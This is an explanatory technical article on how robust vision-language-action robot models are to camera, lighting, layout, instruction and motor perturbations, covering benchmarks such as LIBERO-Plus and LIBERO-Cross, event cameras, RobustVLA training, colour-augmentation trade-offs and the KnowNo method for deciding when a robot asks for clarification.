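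In *Look Before Acting*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied three VLAs, including OpenVLA and π0. These models process tokens in a stack of layers. The researchers erased the image tokens covering the arm and the object, one layer at a time, and measured how far the predicted movement then was from the recorded one. Erasing them in the early layers increased the error substantially, while erasing them in the deepest layers hardly changed it. Luo and colleagues interpret this as the models relying less on vision in deeper layers. However, the models may have already copied what they needed into other tokens before the deepest layers, so the experiment is only weak evidence that VLAs neglect the object in front of them.

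### Instructions that make no difference

Rewording the instruction lowered the ten models' scores by 25 points on average, less than any other perturbation except a new background. OpenVLA-OFT's score fell by only 16 points, which might suggest that the model understands language well.

Robustness to rewording could also mean that a VLA ignores its instructions. If its output is the same for every instruction, rewording can't reduce its success rate, so it would get a perfect score for robustness to rewording. To check that the model understands instructions, a tester has to change what the instruction means and see whether the robot's behaviour changes too.

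Fei and colleagues first tried leaving the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT's success in the object suite barely changed, and they report a significant drop only in the long suite. They then changed the target named in the instruction, for example telling the robot to pick up the butter when the original task was to pick up the alphabet soup, and changed the success check to match. Success fell to nearly zero. In nearly all the cases they examined, the arm carried out the original task and put the soup in the basket.

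The demonstrations make this shortcut easy to learn. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, a model can identify the task from the picture alone, so training never penalises it for ignoring the words.

Scores for the separate suites support this explanation. In the goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. On the final benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded with reworded instructions in 99.0% of trials in the object suite but only 53.2% in the goal suite. For π0, the figures were 70.0% and 39.3%. The models therefore seem to use words where the training scenes made them necessary. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that blank instructions greatly reduced success only in the long suite, because they should have reduced it in the goal suite too.

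The same problem appears in another benchmark, RoboCasa. *LangForce* (2026) describes a VLA trained without instructions that succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated RoboCasa tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. Because a robot can do almost as well on these tasks without instructions, they are a poor test of whether it follows them.

Models can also react to a word without using the image. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6 with red and blue targets at the top and bottom of the scene, in arrangements that broke the pattern of the training data. The model moved in the right direction every time when the instruction named a position, but only 5% of the time when it named a colour, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A score so far below chance means that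 the model was responding to the colour word, but wrongly, with "red" triggering a downward movement wherever the red target was.

A deployer can check for both shortcuts by placing two objects, such as a cup and a bowl, in front of the robot, asking for each in turn, then swapping their places and asking for each again. The robot is ignoring the words if it does the same thing whichever object is requested. If it reaches for the cup's old place when asked for the cup after the swap, it is ignoring the picture. This check should come before any test of whether the robot asks for clarification, because a model that ignores instructions can't detect an ambiguous one.

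### Two perturbations at once

A robot that moves to a new room gets a different background, different light and probably a slightly different camera position all at once. Fei and colleagues therefore tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of perturbations, running 2,000 trials for each pair. They left out reworded instructions because scores on those can be misleading.

If two perturbations act independently, each removes its own fraction of the successes. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of trials without perturbations. Moving the camera leaves 59% of those successes, and changing the starting pose leaves 40%. Together they should leave about 24%, for a success rate of 23.1%, but the measured rate was 19.05%. The table compares such predictions with the measured rates for four pairs of perturbations.

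| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and starting pose | 57.3 | 39.1 | 23.1 | 19.1 |
| Background and camera | 85.8 | 57.3 | 50.6 | 37.7 |
| Background and blur or fog | 85.8 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| Layout and light | 71.8 | 82.1 | 60.7 | 57.2 |

Fei and colleagues express the same idea as a covariance, which measures whether two things occur together more or less often than expected by chance. They calculate it from successful trials only. Suppose the robot makes 2,000 attempts under each of four conditions: no change, a moved camera, a new starting pose, and both changes. At the rates above, it succeeds 1,942, 1,146, 782 and 381 times, for a total of 4,251. The camera was moved in 35.9% of these successes, and the starting pose was new in 27.4%. If the two changes were unrelated, both would be present in 35.9% × 27.4%,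 or 9.8%, of the successes. The actual share is 9.0%. The covariance is the difference, about −0.9 percentage points. It is negative because the combination is harder than expected from the separate effects.

The sign was negative for all 15 pairs, and the researchers found it statistically significant for 12 of them. The other three all involved changed lighting.

A new background alone reduces OpenVLA-OFT's successes by 12%, but when the camera has already moved, the same change reduces the remaining successes by 34%. A deployer who tests one change at a time may therefore overestimate how well the robot will work in a new room, where several things can change at once. These figures come from one model, and others may handle combinations better or worse.

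### What later models have improved

The best models of 2026 do much better on the final benchmark than OpenVLA-OFT, which had an overall success rate of 69.6%. *Flex-π* gives overall rates of 89.0% for Qwen-RobotManip, 91.4% for a version of it that uses additional context, 88.6% for the Flex-π model and 85.7% for π0.5.

Models have improved more on some perturbations than on others, as the next table shows. The figures for π0.5 come from *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026). Those for ABot-M0 come from *RoboSeed* (2026) and are for a version built on the VLM Qwen3.5-4B. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) and *Leap-VLA* (2026) report figures for the models they introduce.

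| Model | Overall | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| π0.5 | 84.6 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 96.1 | 95.2 |
| ABot-M0 with Qwen3.5-4B | 80.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| PLaW-VLA | 72.7 | 41.5 | 73.5 | 93.1 | 93.6 |
| Leap-VLA | 69.2 | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 55.6 |

In this simulator, changes in light and background are now a minor problem for most models. The success rate with changed starting poses has improved the most, from 31.9% for OpenVLA-OFT to 76.6% for π0.5. A moved camera is still difficult. π0.5 fails in about 3% of trials on the original tasks and in 28% with the camera moved.

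*Leap-VLA* shows the opposite pattern. It succeeds more often than the other models in the table when the camera is moved, but in barely half the trials when the light changes. Its developers think it relies on geometry and motion and has adapted too closely to the colours and brightness of its training images. Two models with similar overall scores can therefore have different weaknesses, so a deployer needs the score for the conditions in the building where the robot will work.

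Moved objects also remain a problem, though this is partly hidden in the overall layout score, which includes trials with extra objects. *StellaVLA* (2026) describes a model that receives a demonstration of the task along with its usual inputs. Its success rate was 23.5 points higher than a similar model's when the camera was moved, but only 0.1 points higher when the layout changed, probably because the demonstration shows the objects in their old positions.

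Much of the progress comes from broader training data. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with varied cameras, light, backgrounds and instructions. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, though this partly reflects practice on nearly the same views, since the training camera angles differed from the test angles by just 5 degrees. Its success rate from new starting poses, which the recordings didn't include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

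Training on other robots and tasks also helps. Without its large collection of robot recordings, Qwen-RobotManip scores 78.3% overall instead of 89.0%. Flex-π scores 88.6% with one seventy-sixth of that data. It is a world-action model, which predicts future video along with actions, and it also learns to predict the scene's three-dimensional shape. World-action models as a whole have no clear advantage over VLAs. *OpenWAM* (2026) found that VLAs generalise better to unfamiliar conditions, but that large and diverse training data can compensate for the weaknesses of either design.

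Some published scores are not comparable. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) excludes the model UniWAM from its comparison because UniWAM's developers had fine-tuned it on LIBERO-Plus itself. *ΔWAM* reports 87.8% overall for its own model, but its scores for the seven perturbations average 82.8% when weighted by the official number of tasks.

Success in LIBERO-Plus also doesn't guarantee success in a different simulator. RoboTwin 2.0-Plus applies the same seven kinds of perturbation to two-arm tasks. *ΔWAM* reports that π0.5's success rate there falls from 78.4% to 49.6% when the light changes and to 27.6% with a new starting pose.

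### Do real robots fail in the same way?

LIBERO-Plus may well exaggerate how fragile VLAs are. The standard demonstrations show each task from a fixed external viewpoint, so a model learns nothing from them about other views. Some of the simulated objects also look little like the real ones. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* that the "cream cheese" in LIBERO is a featureless blue box. A model can't recognise it from photographs of cream cheese on the web and has to memorise which box the words refer to.

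Training on varied recordings improved performance, which confirms that narrow training data causes much of the fragility. Deployers often work with narrow data too. A company that fine-tunes a VLA on a few dozen recordings from one workbench, all from the same camera, creates much the same conditions as LIBERO.

Tsagkas and colleagues tested this situation on a real SO-101 arm, with 16 demonstrations for each combination of object and action. In one scenario, the robot learned to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 centimetres. The researchers then swapped the requests and asked it to rotate the banana. They scored each trial out of three, with points for choosing the right object, performing the right action and completing the task.

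π0.5 earned 95.8% of the points on the combinations it had learned and 38.2% on the swapped ones. Choosing the right object is enough for 33.3%, so it rarely achieved much more than that. It usually went to the banana and then moved it back, as in training. This is better than the LIBERO models that picked up the soup when told to pick up the butter, since π0.5 at least responded to the name of the object. It still ignored the requested action.

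The small number of demonstrations doesn't fully explain the failure. w²VLA, a model that Tsagkas and colleagues designed to process the object and the action separately, learned from the same demonstrations and scored 91.7% on the swapped combinations. But on LIBERO-Plus, its success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved, even though the researchers gave it the exact outlines of the objects. This happened because it had learned to link positions in the picture to movements of the hand.

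Some models also did much worse in other real-robot tests. Tests of Flex-π used a two-armed robot for three tasks with unfamiliar objects and heavy clutter. ManiFlow, an existing model that also uses depth information, completed 26.7 percentage points less of the work than in familiar conditions. π0.5's score fell 25.6 points when it had to open an unfamiliar soft bag, while Flex-π's fell 4.7 points on average.

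Real robots also follow visual habits instead of their instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) proposes predicting each movement twice, with and without the instruction, and amplifying the difference so that the instruction has more influence. This increased task success on real robots by 17.2% on average, which suggests that the unmodified models relied too little on their instructions.

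Real-robot evidence is more limited for changed light and backgrounds. *ΔWAM* reports tests in which π0.5 had to move cooking ingredients with a dexterous hand. Its average progress was 73% in ordinary conditions, 53% under red light, and 10% both under green light and with a new tabletop background. The model that *ΔWAM* introduces made 63% progress in ordinary conditions and at least 60% in the other three. Each figure is an average of only three trials. When π0.5 controlled a different robot to stack bowls, it did better under coloured light (50%) than in ordinary conditions (33%), probably by chance.

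## Robot arms in dim light and with noisy sensors: LIBERO-Cross and RobustVLA

*Event-VLA* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced LIBERO-Cross. Unlike LIBERO-Plus, it tests VLAs in steadily darker scenes. It keeps the original LIBERO tasks and lowers the quality of the robot's camera images at three levels. Ordinary VLAs do almost as well as usual at the first two levels but much worse at the third.

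### A sudden drop at the darkest level

Each level combines dimming, sensor noise and slight motion blur. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio for a mid-grey surface, converted from decibels, and the success rates in percent. MM-ACT is a VLA from 2025. The researchers' own model, Event-VLA, also receives data from a simulated event camera. Each success rate on the three darkened levels comes from 2,000 trials, 500 in each of the four task suites.

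| Level | Dimming | Signal-to-noise ratio | Blur | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | MM-ACT | Event-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | not given | none | 94.2 | 95.4 | 96.3 | 96.5 |
| Mild | 2.3 EV | 6.0 | 1 pixel | 91.7 | 93.9 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| Dark | 3.2 EV | 1.0 | 2 pixels | 89.3 | 91.6 | 93.0 | 96.5 |
| Severe | 4.8 EV | 0.25 | 3 pixels | 61.9 | 61.2 | 69.6 | 95.6 |

π0 loses 5 percentage points over the first 3.2 EV and another 27 over the next 1.5 EV. If a deployer had tested it at the first two levels and extended the trend in a straight line, they would have predicted a success rate of about 87% at the severe level. The measured rate was 61.9%. A few successful tests in moderately dim light are therefore a poor basis for predicting what happens in a darker room. With only three levels, the results also don't show where between "dark" and "severe" the drop begins.

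Noise probably causes most of the drop. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.25, the typical random error in a pixel is four times as large as the signal. That is far more noise than a loss of 4.8 EV would normally cause. By the photon arithmetic used for DarkQA, a pixel that collects 10,000 photons in normal light would still have a ratio of about 19 after that loss. If the dimming applies to stored pixel values instead of light, 4.8 EV corresponds to a loss of about 10.5 EV in the room, and strong noise is more realistic. Without knowing which kind of dimming was used, a deployer can't use the EV figures to judge how dark a real room may get.

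### How an event camera works

An ordinary camera collects light for a fixed time and outputs a complete picture. In an event camera, each pixel works independently and reports only changes in brightness. According to *Recent Event Camera Innovations* (2024), light falling on the pixel produces a current. The pixel's circuit turns this current into a voltage and continuously compares the voltage with a reference. When the difference exceeds a threshold, the pixel outputs an event, which consists of the pixel's position, the time, and whether the brightness rose or fell.

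The pixel outputs an event each time the logarithm of brightness has risen or fallen by a threshold C since the last event, so it responds to ratios of brightness. Suppose C is 0.2, and the edge of a white cup moves across a pixel that was facing a table a quarter as bright. The logarithm rises by ln 4, or about 1.39, so the pixel outputs six events. The cup is four times as bright as the table at both 400 lux and 4 lux, so in theory the number of events is the same.

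According to *Event-Based Vision in Space* (2026), event cameras typically record times to within a microsecond and cope with brightness differences of more than a million to one. They also produce hardly any motion blur, because they don't collect light over a long exposure.

However, a motionless event camera produces no useful signal from a motionless cup. This matters less on a robot's wrist, where the camera's movement makes edges sweep across the pixels. Colour is a harder problem, because events mark an object's edges and contain little information about the evenly coloured surface between them.

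Event cameras also have trouble in very dim light. Random voltage fluctuations produce a high rate of false events, as *Unraveling the paradox of intensity-dependent DVS pixel noise* (2021) describes. The pixels also react more slowly, so the events from a sharp edge spread out over time, as *v2e* (2020) shows with a simulated pixel. These problems begin at about 10 lux, according to *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026).

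### From events to movements

Event-VLA is built on OpenVLA, which takes images and text as input, so a program turns the events of the last 40 milliseconds into three image-like maps. The first emphasises recent changes by weighting each event by e^(−age/3 ms), so a new event counts fully and one from 10 milliseconds ago counts 0.04. The second highlights pixels that are more active than their surroundings. The third counts all the events in the window, which preserves the outlines of things that have moved. All three ignore whether the brightness rose or fell, because rises and falls would otherwise cancel out along a fast-moving edge.

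An encoder converts the maps into tokens, but the pretrained part of the VLA never receives them. It processes the image, the instruction and the robot's state as usual, which gives a set of internal values Z. Only then does the model add the event information:

fused = normalise(Z + Γ × E)

Here E is the event information relevant to each part of Z, and Γ is a gate, with values between 0 and 1, that the model computes. The action part of the model turns the result into a chunk of eight movements. Liu and colleagues chose this arrangement so that events could influence the movements without disturbing what the VLA had learned about pictures and words. With the event input switched off, the trained model still completed 96.2% of the tasks in normal light.

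At the severe level, the model succeeded in 60.6% of trials without event input and 95.6% with it. Using a simpler map that records only how recent the events are lowered success to 91.2%. Mixing event tokens with all the others from the start gave 95.1%, and the difference from 95.6% could easily be chance. However, this mixing added 63 milliseconds to a computation of 162 milliseconds, while Event-VLA's method added about 2.

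### Simulated events from clean pictures

Event-VLA does almost equally well in normal light and at the severe level. The test doesn't seem to make the model's event input any worse in the dark, so one would expect this result.

LIBERO has no event camera, so Liu and colleagues simulated one. They used the v2e software to create artificial events from LIBERO videos, then trained a network to predict event maps directly from video frames. This network supplied the event input during the tests. The researchers describe the dimming, noise and blur as changes to the ordinary images only, so the model apparently receives a degraded image along with an event map made from a clean frame, which still records the edges in the scene.

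This favours the method, because a real event camera in the same dark room would produce false events and react more slowly. The v2e software can simulate both effects, so a harder test is possible. Liu and colleagues gave the network no access to the instruction, the robot's actions or future frames, which prevents the solution from leaking but doesn't make the events any noisier. They acknowledge that their simulation may not capture the noise, timing and calibration errors of a real event camera. The figure of 95.6% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of how the method would perform with a real camera.

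### Real arms in the dark

Liu and colleagues also tested a real Franka Research 3 arm with two ordinary cameras and a DAVIS event camera. It had to put tape and a tennis ball into a box, put milk on a plate and ring a bell. They collected 20 demonstrations of each task and ran 10 trials per task in each kind of light, so every figure below comes from 40 trials.

| Model | Normal light | Low light | Near-dark |
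|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 75.0% | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70.0% | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| Event-VLA | 72.5% | 70.0% | 52.5% |

In near-darkness, Event-VLA succeeded 21 times, compared with 6 for π0 and 5 for OpenVLA-OFT, a gap too large to put down to luck. In low light, it led OpenVLA-OFT by only five trials, which could be luck. Events clearly helped, but Event-VLA's success rate still fell 20 points between normal light and near-darkness, compared with 1 point in the simulator. In one failure, the target object had so little contrast and movement that it triggered too few events for the model to locate it.

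Lighting described only as "low light" or "near-dark" is hard to reproduce. Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *E-VLA*, measured the light at the camera in lux. They mounted a DAVIS346, which records ordinary images and events through the same lens, on the wrist of a small SO100 arm. The robot had to pick up an object and place it in a cup from ten positions. Picking and placing each earned half the credit. The model was based on SmolVLA, an open VLA with about half a billion parameters.

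The researchers trained some versions only on demonstrations at 200 lux and others on demonstrations at 200, 100, 75 and 40 lux. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Light | Images only, trained at 200 lux | Images only, trained at four levels | With events, trained at 200 lux | With events, trained at four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 lux | 65 | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| 40 lux | 30 | 80 | 75 | 100 |
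| 30 lux | 0 | 35 | 70 | 90 |
| 20 lux | 0 | 0 | 45 | 90 |

Dim light caused failures both by making images unfamiliar and by removing information from them. At 40 lux, training on dimmer scenes raised the image-only score from 30% to 80%, so much of the original problem was unfamiliarity. At 20 lux, the same training made no difference because the images were almost black. Artificially darkening and blurring most of the training images didn't help at 20 lux either, and it raised the average across six light levels only from 47.9% to 51.7%. Software that brightened the images helped at 30 lux, but at 20 lux the best brightened version scored only 10%.

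The drop is even steeper than in LIBERO-Cross. Between 40 and 25 lux, a loss of only two-thirds of an EV, the image-only score fell from 80% to 0. With the larger π0.5 in place of SmolVLA, the score still fell from 87.5% at 40 lux to 10% at 25 lux and 0 at 20 lux.

The lux values apply only to this camera and its settings. The camera had low gain and a 10-millisecond exposure, so even at 200 lux its images were rather dark, with an average pixel value of about 60 out of 255. A more sensitive camera would fail at a lower light level. With a 300-millisecond exposure, motion blur reduced the image-only score to 40%, while the two versions with events scored 85% and 90%. A limit such as "at least 50 lux" is therefore incomplete without the camera model and its exposure settings.

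This experiment used events from a real sensor, which also resolves some of the doubts about the simulated ones. The better version with events scored 80% at 4 lux and 35% at 2 lux, where sensor noise began to obscure the signal. Even this robot was not reliable in emergency lighting of 1 lux.

Events helped less with other tasks. At 20 lux, the robot scored 70% on sorting objects by colour, compared with 90% on simple picking and placing. When sorting failed, the robot had usually grasped the object but put it in the wrong cup. Stacking reached only 40%, partly because the object in the gripper blocked the wrist camera's view, which is a problem in any light.

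### When the movement itself is noisy

A robot can also receive a perfect picture, compute the right movement and still move wrongly because a motor has worn or a joint has lost its calibration. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, compared this kind of error with errors in the input. They tested VLAs on LIBERO with 17 perturbations in four groups:

- five changes to the robot's actions, such as random noise, a constant error and sudden spikes
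- six changes to the camera images, including noise, dead pixels, blur and rotation
- three changes to the environment, namely extra objects, varying light and a force that pushes the arm
- three changes to the instruction, from synonyms to typing errors and distracting words

π0 was most fragile when its actions were perturbed. Its success rate was 96.0% without perturbations and, averaged within each group, 44.5% with changed actions, 62.6% with changed images, 74.8% with a changed environment and 80.9% with changed instructions. Within the environment group, π0 succeeded in 94.3% of trials under varying light but only 37.1% when a force pushed the arm. The push also moves the arm off course, so it could be counted as an action error. With that grouping, π0 averages about 43% when its movements are disturbed and 73% when its inputs are changed.

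A constant error in the commands lowered π0's success rate more than random noise ten times as large. On an action scale from −1 to 1, adding 0.03 to every command reduced the success rate to 23.0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 reduced it to 31.4%. Random errors partly cancel out, but a constant error accumulates. For example, if a command of 1 moves the hand 5 centimetres, an extra 0.03 shifts it by 1.5 millimetres at each step. After 100 steps, the hand would be 15 centimetres off unless the model corrected it. Deployers therefore have reason to check calibration regularly, even if the arm's movements look smooth.

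The ranking depends on how strong each perturbation is, and a shift in a motor command has no obvious equivalent in brightness. Guo and colleagues express both as a percentage of the maximum range. By this measure, π0 succeeded in 52.4% of trials with action noise of 2.5% and in none at 5%, whereas a 5% change in pixel values would hardly be visible. The failure at 5%, which equals 0.1 on the action scale, is hard to reconcile with the 31.4% success rate under random noise of 0.3, so π0's exact tolerance is uncertain.

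The image results help explain the sudden drop in LIBERO-Cross. Heavy random pixel noise reduced π0's success rate to 51.4% and OpenVLA's to 0.8%, and setting a tenth of the pixels to extreme values reduced π0's to 20.8%. These models performed well in varying light as long as the picture remained clean.

### Training against the worst case

RobustVLA fine-tunes an existing VLA so that such errors do less harm. Guo and colleagues developed it mainly for π0, which generates a movement by starting with random numbers and refining them. In normal training, the model receives the observation o (the images and the instruction) and x, a mixture of a recorded movement and random noise. It is trained to predict u, the difference between the noise and the recorded movement. The loss is the squared error ‖v(x, o) − u‖², where v(x, o) is the model's prediction.

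RobustVLA adds two terms to this loss. The first concerns actions. For each recorded movement, the program searches for a small change δ that makes the loss as large as possible, with no command changing by more than 0.03. It can't try every change, so it takes three small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The model then trains on both the original and the changed movement, so it learns to predict well for a small range of movements around each demonstration, including the ones it currently handles worst.

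The second term deals with changes to the input. Adding noise to an image or replacing a word with a synonym doesn't change the task, so the correct movement should stay the same. The program therefore changes the input and trains the model to predict the original movement. It also adds a small amount of image noise chosen to make the loss as large as possible.

The program chooses which of many possible input changes to train on by giving each a score of r + √(ln n / k) and picking the highest. Here r measures how much the change has been increasing the loss, n is the number of training steps so far, and k is how often the program has already chosen that change. Because r is measured relative to an average, it can be negative. Suppose that after 100 steps, image rotation has r = 0.2 and 50 uses, while dead pixels have r = −0.1 and 5 uses. Rotation scores about 0.50 and dead pixels about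 0.86, so the program tries dead pixels again, in case the low estimate of r was wrong. Over time, it trains mostly on the changes that increase the loss most.

The complete loss is the sum of the normal loss and these two terms, with equal weights. When the input changes were not chosen in this way, the average success rate under perturbations was 69.3% instead of 76.6%. Training π0 on randomly selected input changes gave 61.8%, slightly less than π0 achieved without any special training.

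### How much the training helped

Guo and colleagues report that RobustVLA outperformed BYOVLA by 12.6 percentage points with π0 and 10.4 with OpenVLA. BYOVLA is an earlier method that uses other AI models to find and paint over distracting parts of the image. Compared with the unmodified models, RobustVLA gained 14.0 and 13.2 points. It also ran about 50 times faster than BYOVLA. In normal conditions, π0's success rate fell only slightly with RobustVLA, from 96.0% to 95.5%.

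The next table averages the results for π0 by type of perturbation.

| Perturbation | π0 | π0 with BYOVLA | π0 with RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 44.5% | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| Images | 62.6% | 66.6% | 90.0% |
| Environment | 74.8% | 75.3% | 76.9% |
| Instruction | 80.9% | 81.8% | 88.5% |
| All 17 | 62.6% | 64.0% | 76.6% |

Most of the improvement was on altered images. With dead pixels, the success rate rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. The model had been trained on image changes of this kind, so this result measures how well it learned them. When a force pushed the arm, a disturbance not included in training, the success rate rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

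Actions remain the weakest group, probably because the training adds no recordings of the robot recovering from a wrong movement. Zhai and colleagues did include some practice of this kind, with 20 demonstrations per task that started from a random arm position.

The gains were larger on a real Fairino FR5 arm. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks, and every model then succeeded every time in undisturbed conditions. The researchers then added a neon light and extra objects, disturbed the motor calibration, used speech with dialects and unusual word order, and applied the simulated image noise to the real camera images. They ran 10 trials per task for each group of perturbations, or 160 per model. RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's.

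More data reduced the gap but didn't close it. On one task, π0's success rate under perturbations rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 65.0% with 100, while RobustVLA's rose from 92.5% to 95.0%.

A model's design can also protect it from degraded images. On the blur and fog images of LIBERO-Plus, w²VLA lost 0.5 points, far less than π0 or OpenVLA-OFT. Tsagkas and colleagues attribute this to how information from the VLM reaches the part of the model that computes movements.

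### Passing each test separately

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, compared the outcomes of individual situations, whereas the LIBERO-Plus tests of paired perturbations compared only overall success rates. They chose 400 starting situations from LIBERO and ran each one with a changed camera position, lighting, starting pose, image quality, motor response or instruction, then with all six changes together.

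The overall success rate can be misleading. At medium strength, OpenVLA-OFT passed all six separate tests but failed the combined one in 13.5% of situations. In another 13.75%, it failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. These two groups almost cancel out, so the overall rate looks predictable even though the outcome changed in more than a quarter of the situations.

The unexpected results for VLA-JEPA, another VLA, were mostly failures. With mild changes, it failed the combined test in 13% of situations, and in three-quarters of those it had passed every separate test. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because some VLAs use random numbers and can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the trials for three such models and found similar rates, but different situations may have failed each time. A combined test therefore needs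 several runs of each situation.

### Robust to light but blind to colour

RobustVLA's training assumes that the correct movement stays the same when the input changes. This is true of noise but not of every change to an image. If a program turns a red ball blue, the correct response to "pick up the red ball" may change too. A model trained to ignore such colour changes becomes less sensitive to lighting but also less able to use colour.

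Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) measured this trade-off in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* by comparing a normally trained SmolVLA with one trained on images with random changes in brightness, contrast, sharpness, saturation and hue, which could shift to any other colour. In simulation, the second model was far more robust under a spotlight chosen to disrupt it, with a success rate of 93.2% in the LIBERO object suite compared with 0% for the normal model.

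The researchers then converted the camera images to shades of grey. In the object suite, the normal model's success rate fell from 89.4% to 10.0%, while the other model's hardly changed, from 89.8% to 90.5%. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the other model had learned to ignore colour and rely on shape and position. The grey images alone don't prove this, because that model's training included images with almost no colour. It might have learned to handle grey images while still using colour when it is available.

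A test on a real SO-101 arm gives stronger evidence. In one task, which didn't require colour vision, the robot had to put a single red ball into a bin. In the other, it had to choose between a red and a blue ball of the same shape. The researchers ran 40 trials of the first task and 80 of the second in each kind of light. They also tested a third version, called ChromaGuard, whose training images varied in everything except hue.

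| SmolVLA training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Red or blue, normal light | Red or blue, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.5% | 0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| All properties varied | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| All except hue varied (ChromaGuard) | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

Varying all the properties made the robot more robust when colour didn't matter, but lowered its score on the colour task in normal light by 30 points. It completed the task with the correct ball 39 times and grasped the wrong ball 37 times, about what chance would produce. The normal model grasped the wrong ball twice, and the ChromaGuard version never did. A deployer who tested only the single-ball task would have seen the improvement and missed the new fault.

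ChromaGuard avoided the trade-off here, but it doesn't work equally well for every model. π0.5 succeeded in only 47.5% of the red-or-blue trials after normal training and 51.3% with ChromaGuard. In both cases, most failures came from grasping the wrong ball. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that π0.5's original training caused this, and keeping hue constant can't give the model an ability it didn't already have.

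Similar colours are harder. Red and pink differ mainly in saturation and brightness, which ChromaGuard varies during training. With a red and a pink object, SmolVLA trained with ChromaGuard succeeded in 82.5% of trials in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight, with 40 trials each. In all 11 failures under the spotlight, the robot grasped the object of the wrong colour.

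## Ambiguous instructions: KnowNo and ASIMOV-Agentic

A robot that can't tell a red object from a pink one could ask the user which to pick up. A short question is often better than a wrong movement, but it only helps if the user has the information the robot lacks. The robot also has to detect that it needs help, which is the harder part.

### Why a robot may need to ask

An instruction sometimes fits several objects. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. It is worth asking the user which bowl they meant, because they can answer in a word and microwaving the metal one could start a fire.

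The user's aim can also be unclear when only one object is involved. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident asks a humanoid to run a bath, "nice and toasty". There is only one bath, but the robot has to choose a temperature, and water that one resident enjoys could hurt another. The robot has to ask what the resident wants or use what it knows about them.

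In other cases the instruction is clear but the robot can't see the scene well enough to follow it, as when a user asks for the blue cup and a black one beside it looks the same in poor light. If the robot asks "which cup?", the user will say "the blue one", which doesn't help the robot tell them apart. Asking "the left one or the right one?" would work, and so would switching on a lamp.

Some requests only look ambiguous. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, an apple and a bottle of water are on the counter, and the user says that "it" is rotten and asks the robot to dispose of it. Grammatically, "it" could mean either object, but water doesn't rot, so asking which one the user means would waste their time.

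### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind developed KnowNo for robots that plan with a large language model (LLM), which processes only text. It was the first method to apply conformal prediction to this kind of planning, and many later methods build on it.

The robot starts with a text description of the scene, such as a list of objects from a detector. The LLM reads the description and the instruction, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The LLM then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score.

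Using letters avoids a bias against long sentences. An LLM's probability for a sentence is found by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a step of five tokens scores 0.33 and a step of ten tokens scores 0.11, even if the longer one is the better plan.

The scores can't be taken at face value, because an option with a score of 0.9 isn't necessarily right nine times out of ten. Conformal prediction deals with this by using past cases to set a threshold with a stated error rate. Someone first collects N calibration cases and marks the right option in each. If f(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the score that the LLM gave to the right option yᵢ in case xᵢ, then

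κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

is high when the LLM considered the right option unlikely. For an error rate ε, the method sorts these values and picks one of them:

q̂ = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest of κ₁, …, κ_N

The brackets mean rounding up. In a new case x, the robot keeps every option whose score is high enough:

C(x) = {y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q̂}

If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user to choose.

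With 400 calibration cases and an error rate of 15%, (N + 1)(1 − ε) is 401 × 0.85, or 340.85, so q̂ is the 341st smallest value. If that value is 0.80, the robot keeps all options with a score of at least 0.20. Suppose "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" scores 0.55, "put the metal bowl in the microwave" scores 0.30, and the other three options share the remaining 0.15. Two options are left, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and that option had scored 0.93, the robot would have acted without asking.

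The guarantee comes from ranking the values of κ. If the new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the order. The chance that it is no larger than the 341st smallest old value is therefore at least 341/401, just over 85%. In those cases the right option is still on the list, and a user who answers correctly will choose it.

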